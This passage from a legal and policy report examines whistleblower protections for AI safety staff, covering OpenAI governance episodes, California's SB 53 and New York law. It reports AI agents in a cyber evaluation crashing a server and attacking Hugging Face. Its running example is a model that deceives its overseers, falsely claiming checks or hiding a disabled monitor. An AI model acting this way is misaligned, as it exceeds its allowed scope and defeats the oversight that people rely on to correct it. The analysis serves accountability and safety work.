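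Employees can still write to the board directly, as the October 2026 letter addressed to the SSC shows, but OpenAI may treat an uninvited email to a director as a breach of its rule against unauthorised channels. An evaluator would be wise to first ask Compliance in writing to forward her objection. If Compliance refuses, she has a record that she tried the official route.

Neither company's anonymous channel normally sends reports directly to the board. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise risks with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names.

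### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-documented case of staff taking concerns about a chief executive to an AI company's board. The people who raised them were far more senior than an ordinary evaluator. Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist and a director, and Mira Murati was chief technology officer.

Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, RTÉ reported. He told Helen Toner, an independent director, about his concerns. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo with screenshots, most or all of which had come from Murati. He used disappearing email and did not send the memo to Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, he explained that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", referring to the discussions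 with the directors.

The directors already had reasons to distrust the CEO. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board not being well informed. Tasha McCauley, another director, described resistance to oversight and repeated crises. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

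One allegation bears directly on returning a model to service. Peters reports in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety* that, according to Murati's testimony, Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from review by the deployment safety board, the internal body that checked launches. Sutskever had included this in his memo, but he had not asked the lawyer concerned, and he said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. Murati described her own complaints about Altman as "completely management related". The directors were therefore acting on a pattern of alleged dishonesty rather than on the danger of any one model.

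On 16 November four directors, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever, signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the rest of this account comes from messages and testimony described in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Murati soon began working for Altman's return, and the directors replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee. More than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to accept, including Murati, whose name came first, and Sutskever.

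Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and so did Sutskever.

Many employees signed because they wanted Altman back, but some had other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Executives also told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. The directors could legally dismiss him, but they couldn't make employees stay and work for his successor.

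The board also gave staff little reason to side with it. It published almost none of its evidence, and the people who had supplied that evidence kept quiet. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." In hindsight, Sutskever thought the directors had rushed because they lacked experience.

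Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had barely explained it to him, according to Quartz (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with him and OpenAI against Musk, who plans to appeal. The case was about Musk's claims over OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict is not evidence of whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

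Leopold Aschenbrenner had much less power. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems once they become more capable than people. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger TheZvi summarised the account Aschenbrenner gave in a 2024 podcast interview.

By that account, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and research secrets from spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. The human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. When the company later investigated his conduct, it questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him, someone told him he was being fired rather than warned because of the memo.

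OpenAI gave a different reason, which we know here only from Aschenbrenner's account. The company said he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. It pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks, in 2027 or 2028. It also said he had not been forthcoming when asked who had received the document, and it disliked how he had discussed AI policy with outsiders. Aschenbrenner replies that he had removed the confidential parts, that the dates were already public, and that OpenAI staff commonly shared material and discussed policy in this way.

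TheZvi sympathises with Aschenbrenner but warns that his account may be incomplete or inaccurate. Both sides could also be partly right, since a company can have a real rule against sharing documents and still enforce it mainly against people who have annoyed its leaders. The remark about the memo is the strongest evidence that this happened, but we have only Aschenbrenner's word for it.

By Aschenbrenner's account, he received the earlier warning for contacting the board, which makes it more revealing than his dismissal. Directors are part of the company and responsible for its security, so giving them a memo about security leaks nothing to outsiders. If managers can discipline staff for contacting directors, directors will hear only what managers choose to tell them. Aschenbrenner was also close to receiving shares worth almost a million dollars, and lost them when he turned down an offer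 to let him keep them if he signed OpenAI's exit papers.

### What directors lack

Both cases suggest that a director's formal power is of little use without information. Company leadership briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations of major models. Kolter's right to see whatever the company's directors see helps, but if management leaves a failed test out of the directors' papers, it will be missing from his too.

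The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly a company can decide on a return to service, possibly without the board's knowledge. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by AI agents with a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Resuming the evaluations was a return to service, and it came only three days after the crash. Nobody has said publicly whether the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew about it. OpenAI has since put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation, which is useful but came too late to affect the decision to resume.

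Directors also have little time. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings. A part-time committee without its own analysts can't rerun the evaluator's 200 tests, so it has to rely on her reading of them or on management's. But it can ask for more data, and Kolter's testimony shows that such requests are sometimes enough to delay a model.

OpenAI's board may find it easier to hold back one model than to replace the chief executive, as it tried to do in November 2023, because a hold doesn't require 750 people to accept a new boss. Most employees would lose little from a delay of some weeks, and the SSC reportedly met no resistance when it asked for one. A long halt to a model that earned much of the company's revenue would be harder to sustain. If the chief executive refused to comply, or threatened to leave, the directors would again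 have to consider whether they could replace him, which they failed to do in 2023.

### When is it worth going to the board?

The best argument for taking an objection to the board is that directors can act quickly. A model that has just returned to service can cause harm within days, and nobody else inside the company can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's directors removed a chief executive with one signed document, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a model without proving that anyone broke a rule.

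An evaluator also has first-hand evidence, which the directors of 2023 mostly lacked. Sutskever said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that a second-hand report is "an invitation for further investigation". The evaluator ran the tests herself, so she can give a director the results, the transcripts of the three deceptions, and the executive's written reason for going ahead. She should ask for something small enough to grant quickly, such as a two-week delay while somebody outside her team repeats the tests. The board could agree to that without deciding whether it still trusts the chief executive.

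Her case would be stronger still if someone had skipped a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit's board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid him, and he was assuming facts that OpenAI disputed. But the principle is hard to argue with, and it gives directors a reason to act before they know whether the model is safe.

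A company could let the author of a written safety objection send it directly to a named director if leadership overrules the objection and the model has already crossed a behavioural red line. There is a fair case for keeping the right this narrow, because part-time directors could not read every complaint from a staff of thousands, and managers could not do their jobs if every lost argument went to the board. Cases that meet both conditions should be rare enough for a part-time committee to read.

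## What does California's SB 53 protect?

A company can refuse to let an overruled evaluator take her case to its directors, but California limits how it may punish her for reporting certain dangers and breaches of law. SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced AI models to report the worst incidents to the state and forbids them to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The largest must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The act also added a chapter on whistleblowers, sections 1107 to 1107.2, to the state's Labor Code. The chapter protects an employee from retaliation if her report and the person she gives it to fit the definitions, but it doesn't let her stop a model's return to service.

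### Two levels of protection

California's whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a law or regulation. Before SB 53, it was of little use to AI safety staff because returning a dangerous model to service usually broke no law. Now, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, it protects any employee of a developer who reports that the developer failed to disclose a critical safety incident, made misleading statements about its safety measures, or broke its own safety framework.

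Section 1107.1 applies only to covered employees, broadly the staff who work on the most serious risks, but it also protects them when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The table compares the two sections, using the texts on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Covered employees of a frontier developer |
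| What they can report | A breach of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A breach of SB 53's duties, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | Anyone with authority over the employee, or an employee with authority to investigate or correct the breach | Anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
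| Trade secrets | The employer can still enforce its confidentiality rules | No exception for trade secrets |
| Relatives who work for the employer | Protected | Not mentioned |

A covered employee can rely on both sections at once. Section 1102.5 protects a report even if making it was part of the employee's job, so the company can't argue that the evaluator was only doing her job when she wrote up the deceptions. Section 1107.1 has no such wording, but it was written for people whose job is to assess risk, and a court that excluded reports made in the course of that job would leave them very little protection under it.

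Section 1107.1 may protect a safety employee better than section 1102.5 if she wants to hand over evidence. An employer could claim that its safety test transcripts are trade secrets, and section 1102.5 lets it act against an employee who discloses trade secrets. Under section 1107.1, a developer may not use any policy or contract to prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. An engineer outside the safety team would take a bigger risk by sending the same transcripts to the state.

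The Institute criticises SB 53 for leaving out whistleblowers' relatives, which matters in the Bay Area because both partners in a couple often work in AI. Section 1102.5 does cover relatives, so they lack protection only when the report concerns a danger that breaks no law.

### Who is a covered employee?

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The whistleblower chapter, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, lists four kinds of incident:

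- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or damage to property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

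The evaluator is very probably covered because her job is to find out whether a model deceives its overseers. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law's definition of an incident for requiring dramatic harm. However, her list of incidents omits deception, the only kind that requires no harm.

It is much less clear who else is covered. The Institute points out that anyone working on information security helps to prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff, while a narrow one could cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. A court may have to choose between these readings, and an employee who wrongly assumes she is covered will find out only after she has made her report.

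Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who report a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. The four kinds of incident determine who is a covered employee. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects most warnings only once somebody has been hurt, but the text does not support this. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, sounded unsure when asked in November 2025 whether the protection applies before harm occurs, but he correctly answered, "I think it would be before or after".

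### What is a catastrophic risk?

The danger itself has to be enormous. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
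- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion dollars.

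An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a risk is this large. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, therefore went too far when she told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show it. But the employee must also believe that the danger is "specific and substantial", and the act sets no probability threshold for those words. The Institute expects this uncertainty to deter people, since the harm a new kind of model might do is very hard to estimate.

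### Whom can she tell?

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, directly or through the state's whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. Luskin finds it unclear whether the act means California's Attorney General or the federal one, but this should make no difference because the federal Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. Both Luskin and the Institute doubt that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

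Section 1107.1 does not list the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that receives companies' incident reports, as a recipient for employees' reports. An employee who reports a breach of law can still report it to OES under section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency.

Inside the company, the evaluator's written objection went to an executive with authority over the decision. If he also has authority over her, he is a permitted recipient. A company director probably counts as well, because the board has authority over everyone who works there. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee qualifies less clearly, because he is neither an employee nor a director of the company. A court might not accept that the nonprofit's control of the company gives him authority over a particular evaluator.

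### The anonymous channel and the good-faith gap

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. According to section 1107.1 on FindLaw, the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. An evaluator who thinks the chief executive broke the framework therefore has reason to name him in the report, because otherwise the company must show it to him.

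An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith (roughly, honestly) that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. But the ban on retaliation covers her only if she has reasonable cause for the belief, meaning that a sensible person who knew what she knew could believe the same thing. As the Institute points out, she can therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose her anonymity and her job, and have no claim under section 1107.1.

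The gap would matter less if anonymity were reliable. The act does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report, and the Institute thinks companies will often succeed, particularly if they open the channel only to covered employees. The evaluator should act as if she had no anonymity. Before she reports, she needs to write down the facts that would make her belief look reasonable to a stranger.

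The Institute also finds it unclear what makes a process "reasonable", for instance whether the company's own lawyers could run it. Section 1102.5 probably protects any employee who uses the channel to report a breach of law, but the company doesn't have to give every employee access to it.

A developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending them one every year and having them acknowledge it. If the evaluator has received a notice, that is some evidence that the company considers her covered.

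### What can a court give her?

A covered employee can sue over retaliation. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. She can also ask for a temporary order, such as one that lets her keep her job while the case continues. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider how the case could frighten other employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

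These orders concern only the employee, so a judge could reinstate the evaluator while the model she objected to stays in service.

Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to Californian employment law, notes that the employer also owes damages under section 1102.5. In addition, the employer must pay the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes. The Institute calls the penalty meagre and expects any deterrence to come from damages and court orders.

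Even the $10,000 may not be available to somebody who reported only a danger, because the Labor Code attaches the penalty to violations of section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 has no penalty of its own. Luskin adds that SB 53 does not specify back pay or other damages, and does not stop companies from requiring private arbitration. The act also does not mention shares, which can be worth more to AI staff than their salaries. The evaluator therefore has a much clearer claim to money if she can identify a breach of law. Luskin also suggests a route that does not depend on SB 53's definitions, since California's courts already let employees sue over a dismissal that goes against public policy.

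### Breaking the framework breaks the law

For someone opposing a return to service, the most important provision of SB 53 is the requirement that a large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation. An employee's report of noncompliance, which used to concern only a company's promise, can now be a report of a breach of law.

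Whether SB 53 protects a report of a broken promise depends on which document contains the promise. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary. An Anthropic employee who reports a breach of the RSP may therefore not be reporting a breach of law, even though the company describes such reports as legally protected. She would need to check whether the compliance framework contains the same rule. If it doesn't, she could argue that the RSP also fits the act's definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and that a developer can't escape its duty under the act by calling one of its two documents voluntary. That argument is reasonable, but the act requires only "a" framework, and Anthropic has said that the compliance framework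 is the one it published to meet that requirement.

OpenAI's employees face a similar question, because the company's Frontier Governance Framework leaves some rules to its older Preparedness Framework. An employee could argue that the parts of the older framework that the newer one refers to have become binding too.

The duty to follow a framework applies only to large frontier developers. These are developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using about 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (METR, 2026). The revenue figure includes companies under common control. Developers that meet only the computing condition must still report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and refrain from retaliation.

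There is no official list of these companies. In January 2026, the Institute counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so the Institute's count was probably too low even then. Anthropic had already been the first major company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

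Anthropic and OpenAI have both written frameworks for SB 53, so their employees can reasonably assume that the duty applies. Google and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold, so only the computing power test is in question for them, and their newest models very likely meet it. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed which companies the policy should cover among the choices California faces in carrying it out. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027.

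SB 53 can give the evaluator who found three deceptions in 200 tests strong protection or very little, depending on what the company has written and said. The three versions of her case below assume that she works in California for a large frontier developer and is a covered employee.

### If the framework sets a limit

Suppose the framework allows a model withdrawn for deception to return only if it deceives in no more than 1% of a set of tests, and the evaluator measures 1.5%. Returning the model to service would violate the framework and therefore SB 53, and any employee who has seen the results could report this to a manager or a government agency. Both sections protect the evaluator, and she doesn't need to show that the model could kill anyone.

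The company might reply that the true rate is below 1% and that the tests happened to go badly. This is possible, since a model that deceived exactly 1% of the time would still produce three or more deceptions in about a third of such test runs. But if the limit applies to the test result, the true rate doesn't matter. If the limit applies to the model's true rate, the evaluator may be wrong and still have had reasonable cause, because 1.5% was the best estimate from her evidence.

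Her timing could also cause trouble. Because she objected before the model returned, the company could argue that there was no violation yet for her to disclose. Section 1102.5 partly addresses this, since it also forbids punishing an employee because the employer believes she may make a report. It would be safer to write again after the return and name the rule that the company has broken. If she objects only that the model is unsafe, that may not count as reporting a violation.

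If an executive told her to sign the approval, she could also refuse, and section 1102.5 would protect her refusal if signing would break the law. But the subsection on refusals doesn't mention reasonable cause, so she may have to be right about the breach, whereas to report a breach she only needs reasonable cause to believe there was one.

The company could instead raise or remove the limit before it returns the model. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to the framework, along with a justification. It could raise the limit to 2% on Monday, return the model on Tuesday and publish the new text a month later. It is unsettled whether a developer can rely on an unpublished revision or must follow the published version until it publishes the new one. An employee who reported the return during that month could reasonably argue that the published limit still applied.

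### If the framework leaves the matter to judgement

The evaluator's position is much weaker in the original example, where the framework left the decision to an executive's judgement. The executive broke no rule, so section 1102.5 does not protect her objection, and she has to rely on the part of section 1107.1 that covers catastrophic risk.

Whether the law protects her then depends on what the model was hiding. If it claimed three times to have run a check that it had skipped, she would struggle to connect this with 50 deaths. If instead it concealed having switched off a monitor, is highly skilled at cyberattacks, and is about to be given work inside customers' networks, she can describe a single incident in which it evades control and does a billion dollars of damage. The executive can still argue that the risk is small. She doesn't have to win that argument, but a judge could decide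 that a risk which a competent review had accepted was not "substantial", and nobody can tell her in advance how a judge would rule.

SB 53 would not protect a colleague who read the same results and sent the same report but was not a covered employee.

The evaluator also can't treat her results as a critical safety incident that the company failed to report, because deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. The conduct that led the company to withdraw the model might count. If the model deceived its overseers during ordinary work, in a way that demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company had 15 days to tell OES. The same deadline would apply if the model did so again after its return. Missing the deadline breaks the law, and any employee can report it.

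She should also read the company's documents. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it gives customers a substantially modified model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Its framework must describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a company could argue that retraining the model did not require a new report. Returning the model only to the company's own staff does not count as deployment under the act, but the company must still send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If her tests were part of such an assessment and the summary wrongly presents them as having found no problems, she has a breach to report even though the decision to return the model was lawful.

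### If the company says the problem is fixed

Suppose the framework leaves the matter to judgement, but the company announces that it has fixed the model's deception. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids a large developer to make such statements about whether it follows its framework. Any employee with reasonable cause to think the announcement is misleading can report it, so the announcement may widen the protection for staff who object.

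The company has two good replies. One is that the announcement was about the model's honesty and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The evaluator can answer that the act lists evading a developer's control among the causes of catastrophe and requires frameworks to deal with models that circumvent oversight. This answer is stronger if the announcement was about deceiving overseers rather than lying to customers.

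The other reply is that the act excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. If the model deceived in 120 of the 200 tests before retraining and in 3 afterwards, an executive might honestly call the problem fixed. It would be harder for him to claim good faith if he had received her objection before he approved the announcement. If the company had said only that retraining greatly reduced the deception, the statement would have been true and she would have nothing to report.

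Even if the company's excuse succeeds, SB 53 protects her as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that the statement broke the law. It covers only reports to the government or within the company, so it does not protect her if she posts the real figures online.

### Who and what the law leaves out

Both sections protect only employees. Contractors do much of the industry's safety testing, and the Public Press reports that they often outnumber employees. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that he is an employee, but he would risk his job by trying.

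Outside evaluators are in a worse position because legislators removed protection for them at the last minute, as Ganz and Koch explain in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. If the company hired an outside firm to repeat the 200 tests and the firm also found three deceptions, a non-disclosure agreement could stop the firm from warning the company's board, a regulator or the public. This is strange, because an outside tester depends less on the company than the evaluator does and could confirm that she was right.

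The threshold also excludes some serious harms. The Institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths falls below it, and that hundreds of deaths at different times and places wouldn't count because they wouldn't come from a single incident. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count either, however large.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that a serious incident can fall below these limits. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a company to report it, according to Mission Local. To warn the Attorney General beforehand, an OpenAI employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, or would have had to identify a rule that had been broken.

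The state offers some confidentiality, though not enough to rely on. The Institute is nearly right that reports to the Attorney General carry no guarantee of anonymity or confidentiality. However, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) points out that the whistleblower hotline law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce anonymous annual summaries of those reports.

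After the initial review she has less protection. The Attorney General and OES may pass her report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The act doesn't tell them to consider whether the report would identify her. She would do better to use the hotline than to send a signed letter. It would also help to leave out details only she could know, if the report still makes sense without them.

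### How legislators narrowed the bill

For most of its time in the legislature, the bill protected more people than the final law does. In March 2025 it covered all employees of a developer, according to the Senate committee's analysis, and the Public Press found that early drafts also included contractors, board members and corporate officers. This matched the advice of the expert group Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, which recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties.

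Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments replaced dozens of lines of the bill and limited the new protections to covered employees. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that recent amendments had gone into print only late the previous week, and that some advocates might not have had time to respond. Asked soon after the bill passed, Wiener could not recall the reasons for the late changes, and his office would not say who had been involved. A spokesman confirmed that the senator had talked to TechNet, a technology trade group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". None of this shows who asked for the narrower definition.

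Some changes after March helped whistleblowers. The March version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the final figure. It also did not require companies to follow a published framework, so an employee could not have reported a breach of one. The final act better protects an evaluator whose company has broken its own rules, but the March version would have been much better for an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no rule.

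Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower definition. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more people would use them unfairly, and that companies worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. The Institute is mostly critical of the limit but sees one advantage, which is that people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

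That is a good reason to protect safety staff, but not to exclude everyone else. The reasonable-cause requirement already excludes uninformed reports. An engineer who runs the training jobs may see a model disable a monitor before any evaluator does, and a contractor who tested the model may know how it behaves better than any employee. Protecting only a small group also makes it easier for a company to work out who made an anonymous report.

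### OpenAI's proposed amendments

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposals. Developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation as well. OpenAI defines these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The company also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

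None of the proposals that Constantin reports would change the whistleblower chapter. It would still exclude contractors and outside evaluators, keep its current threshold, and leave the gap between good faith and reasonable cause.

They could still help employees indirectly, because section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported a developer for breaching a new duty. If the law required OpenAI to monitor models in training and the company switched the monitors off, an engineer with no safety role could tell the state and be protected. The 2026 legislative session has ended, and the governor's deadline for signing its bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Any amendment he had not signed by then must wait until 2027.

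## Which other laws protect AI safety staff?

SB 53 gives little or no protection to contractors, to engineers outside the safety team who see a danger that breaks no law, or to anyone who works outside California. Other laws cover some of these people. New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom protect staff who warn of a danger to the public even if the company has broken no rule. The US federal laws now in force mostly protect staff only if they report a breach of law or a fraud on investors, and the European Union requires them to report a breach of its AI rules. These conditions are the main gap for someone contesting a return to service, because an executive who looks at 3 deceptions in 200 tests and wrongly decides that the model is safe enough may have broken no law and misled nobody.

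Which employment law applies usually depends on where a person works, so an evaluator can't simply pick the most generous one. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Law and status | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Labor Law, section 740 (in force) | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or an American public body, including members of Congress | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation |
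| Illinois Whistleblower Act (in force; AI additions from 1 January 2027) | Employees | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | A supervisor, senior officer, director or government agency | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs and capped extra damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill, not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a danger, or a security weakness | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company with authority | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
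| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (in force) | Employees of publicly traded companies and of their contractors | Fraud on shareholders, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules | A supervisor, an internal investigator, a federal agency or Congress | Reinstatement, back pay and other losses |
| Dodd-Frank Act and SEC Rule 21F-17 (in force, private companies included) | People who report to the SEC | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement and double back pay; sometimes an award |
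| EU Whistleblower Directive (applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026) | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | The employer, a national authority or the AI Office; in some cases the public | Compensation and temporary orders under national law |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act (in force) | Employees and some other workers | A danger to anyone's health or safety, a crime, or a breach of a legal duty | The employer or a listed body; others on stricter conditions | Uncapped compensation and temporary orders |

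### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, fills the largest gap in SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* requires only that an employee who reports a practice reasonably believe it poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI reads this as covering significant harm to even one person.

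Suppose the returned model checks prescriptions for a pharmacy chain, and in each of the three deceptions it claimed to have run a check it had skipped. An evaluator in New York could report this as a danger to patients, but one in California would have to link it to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

Section 740 also protects an employee who objects to the dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it, whether or not doing so is part of her job. This fits the evaluator's case because she objected in writing. She could also refuse to approve a return that was lawful but dangerous. Repeating the objection once the model is back in service would help her, since the company could argue that she had objected only to a plan and that the law covers only practices.

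Before she goes to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. One of the exceptions lets her go straight to the authorities if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the practice and won't correct it. An executive's decision to return the model to service after reading her objection is good evidence of both.

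The definition of a supervisor includes anyone who directs an employee's work, and any manager who can correct the "violation of the law, rule or regulation" she complains of. If she tells only an executive who doesn't manage her about a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that she never told a supervisor. Copying her own manager into the email would avoid that argument.

Individual contractors have the same protection as employees, unless they employ people themselves. An outside testing firm therefore has no protection. Its staff have only a little, because the law covers reports about "the employer", and the dangerous practice is that of the firm's client.

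An employee who wins under Section 740 can recover "lost wages, benefits and other remuneration", which gives her a better argument for lost shares than SB 53 does. She has two years to sue and can have a jury, but the judge can make her pay the company's legal fees if her case had no basis in law or fact. Section 740 also lacks SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent a disclosure, so she would need advice before handing over confidential transcripts.

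### What the RAISE Act adds

New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act has no section on employees, but it creates new legal requirements whose violations they can report.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and bars all frontier developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk. Once the act is in force, section 740 will protect employees and contractors who report a breach of either rule. Developers will also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. If a returned model deceived its overseers again in ordinary work, and the deception was serious enough to count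 as a critical safety incident, staff would know within days whether the company had complied.

Any member of the public can report such an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so an evaluator who uses the public form has no guarantee that anyone will look at her report.

The RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so it binds Californian companies too. California's section 1102.5 protects reports that a company has broken a "state or federal statute", and an employee in San Francisco could argue that this includes a New York statute such as the RAISE Act. However, a court might decide that the legislature meant only California statutes.

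### Illinois

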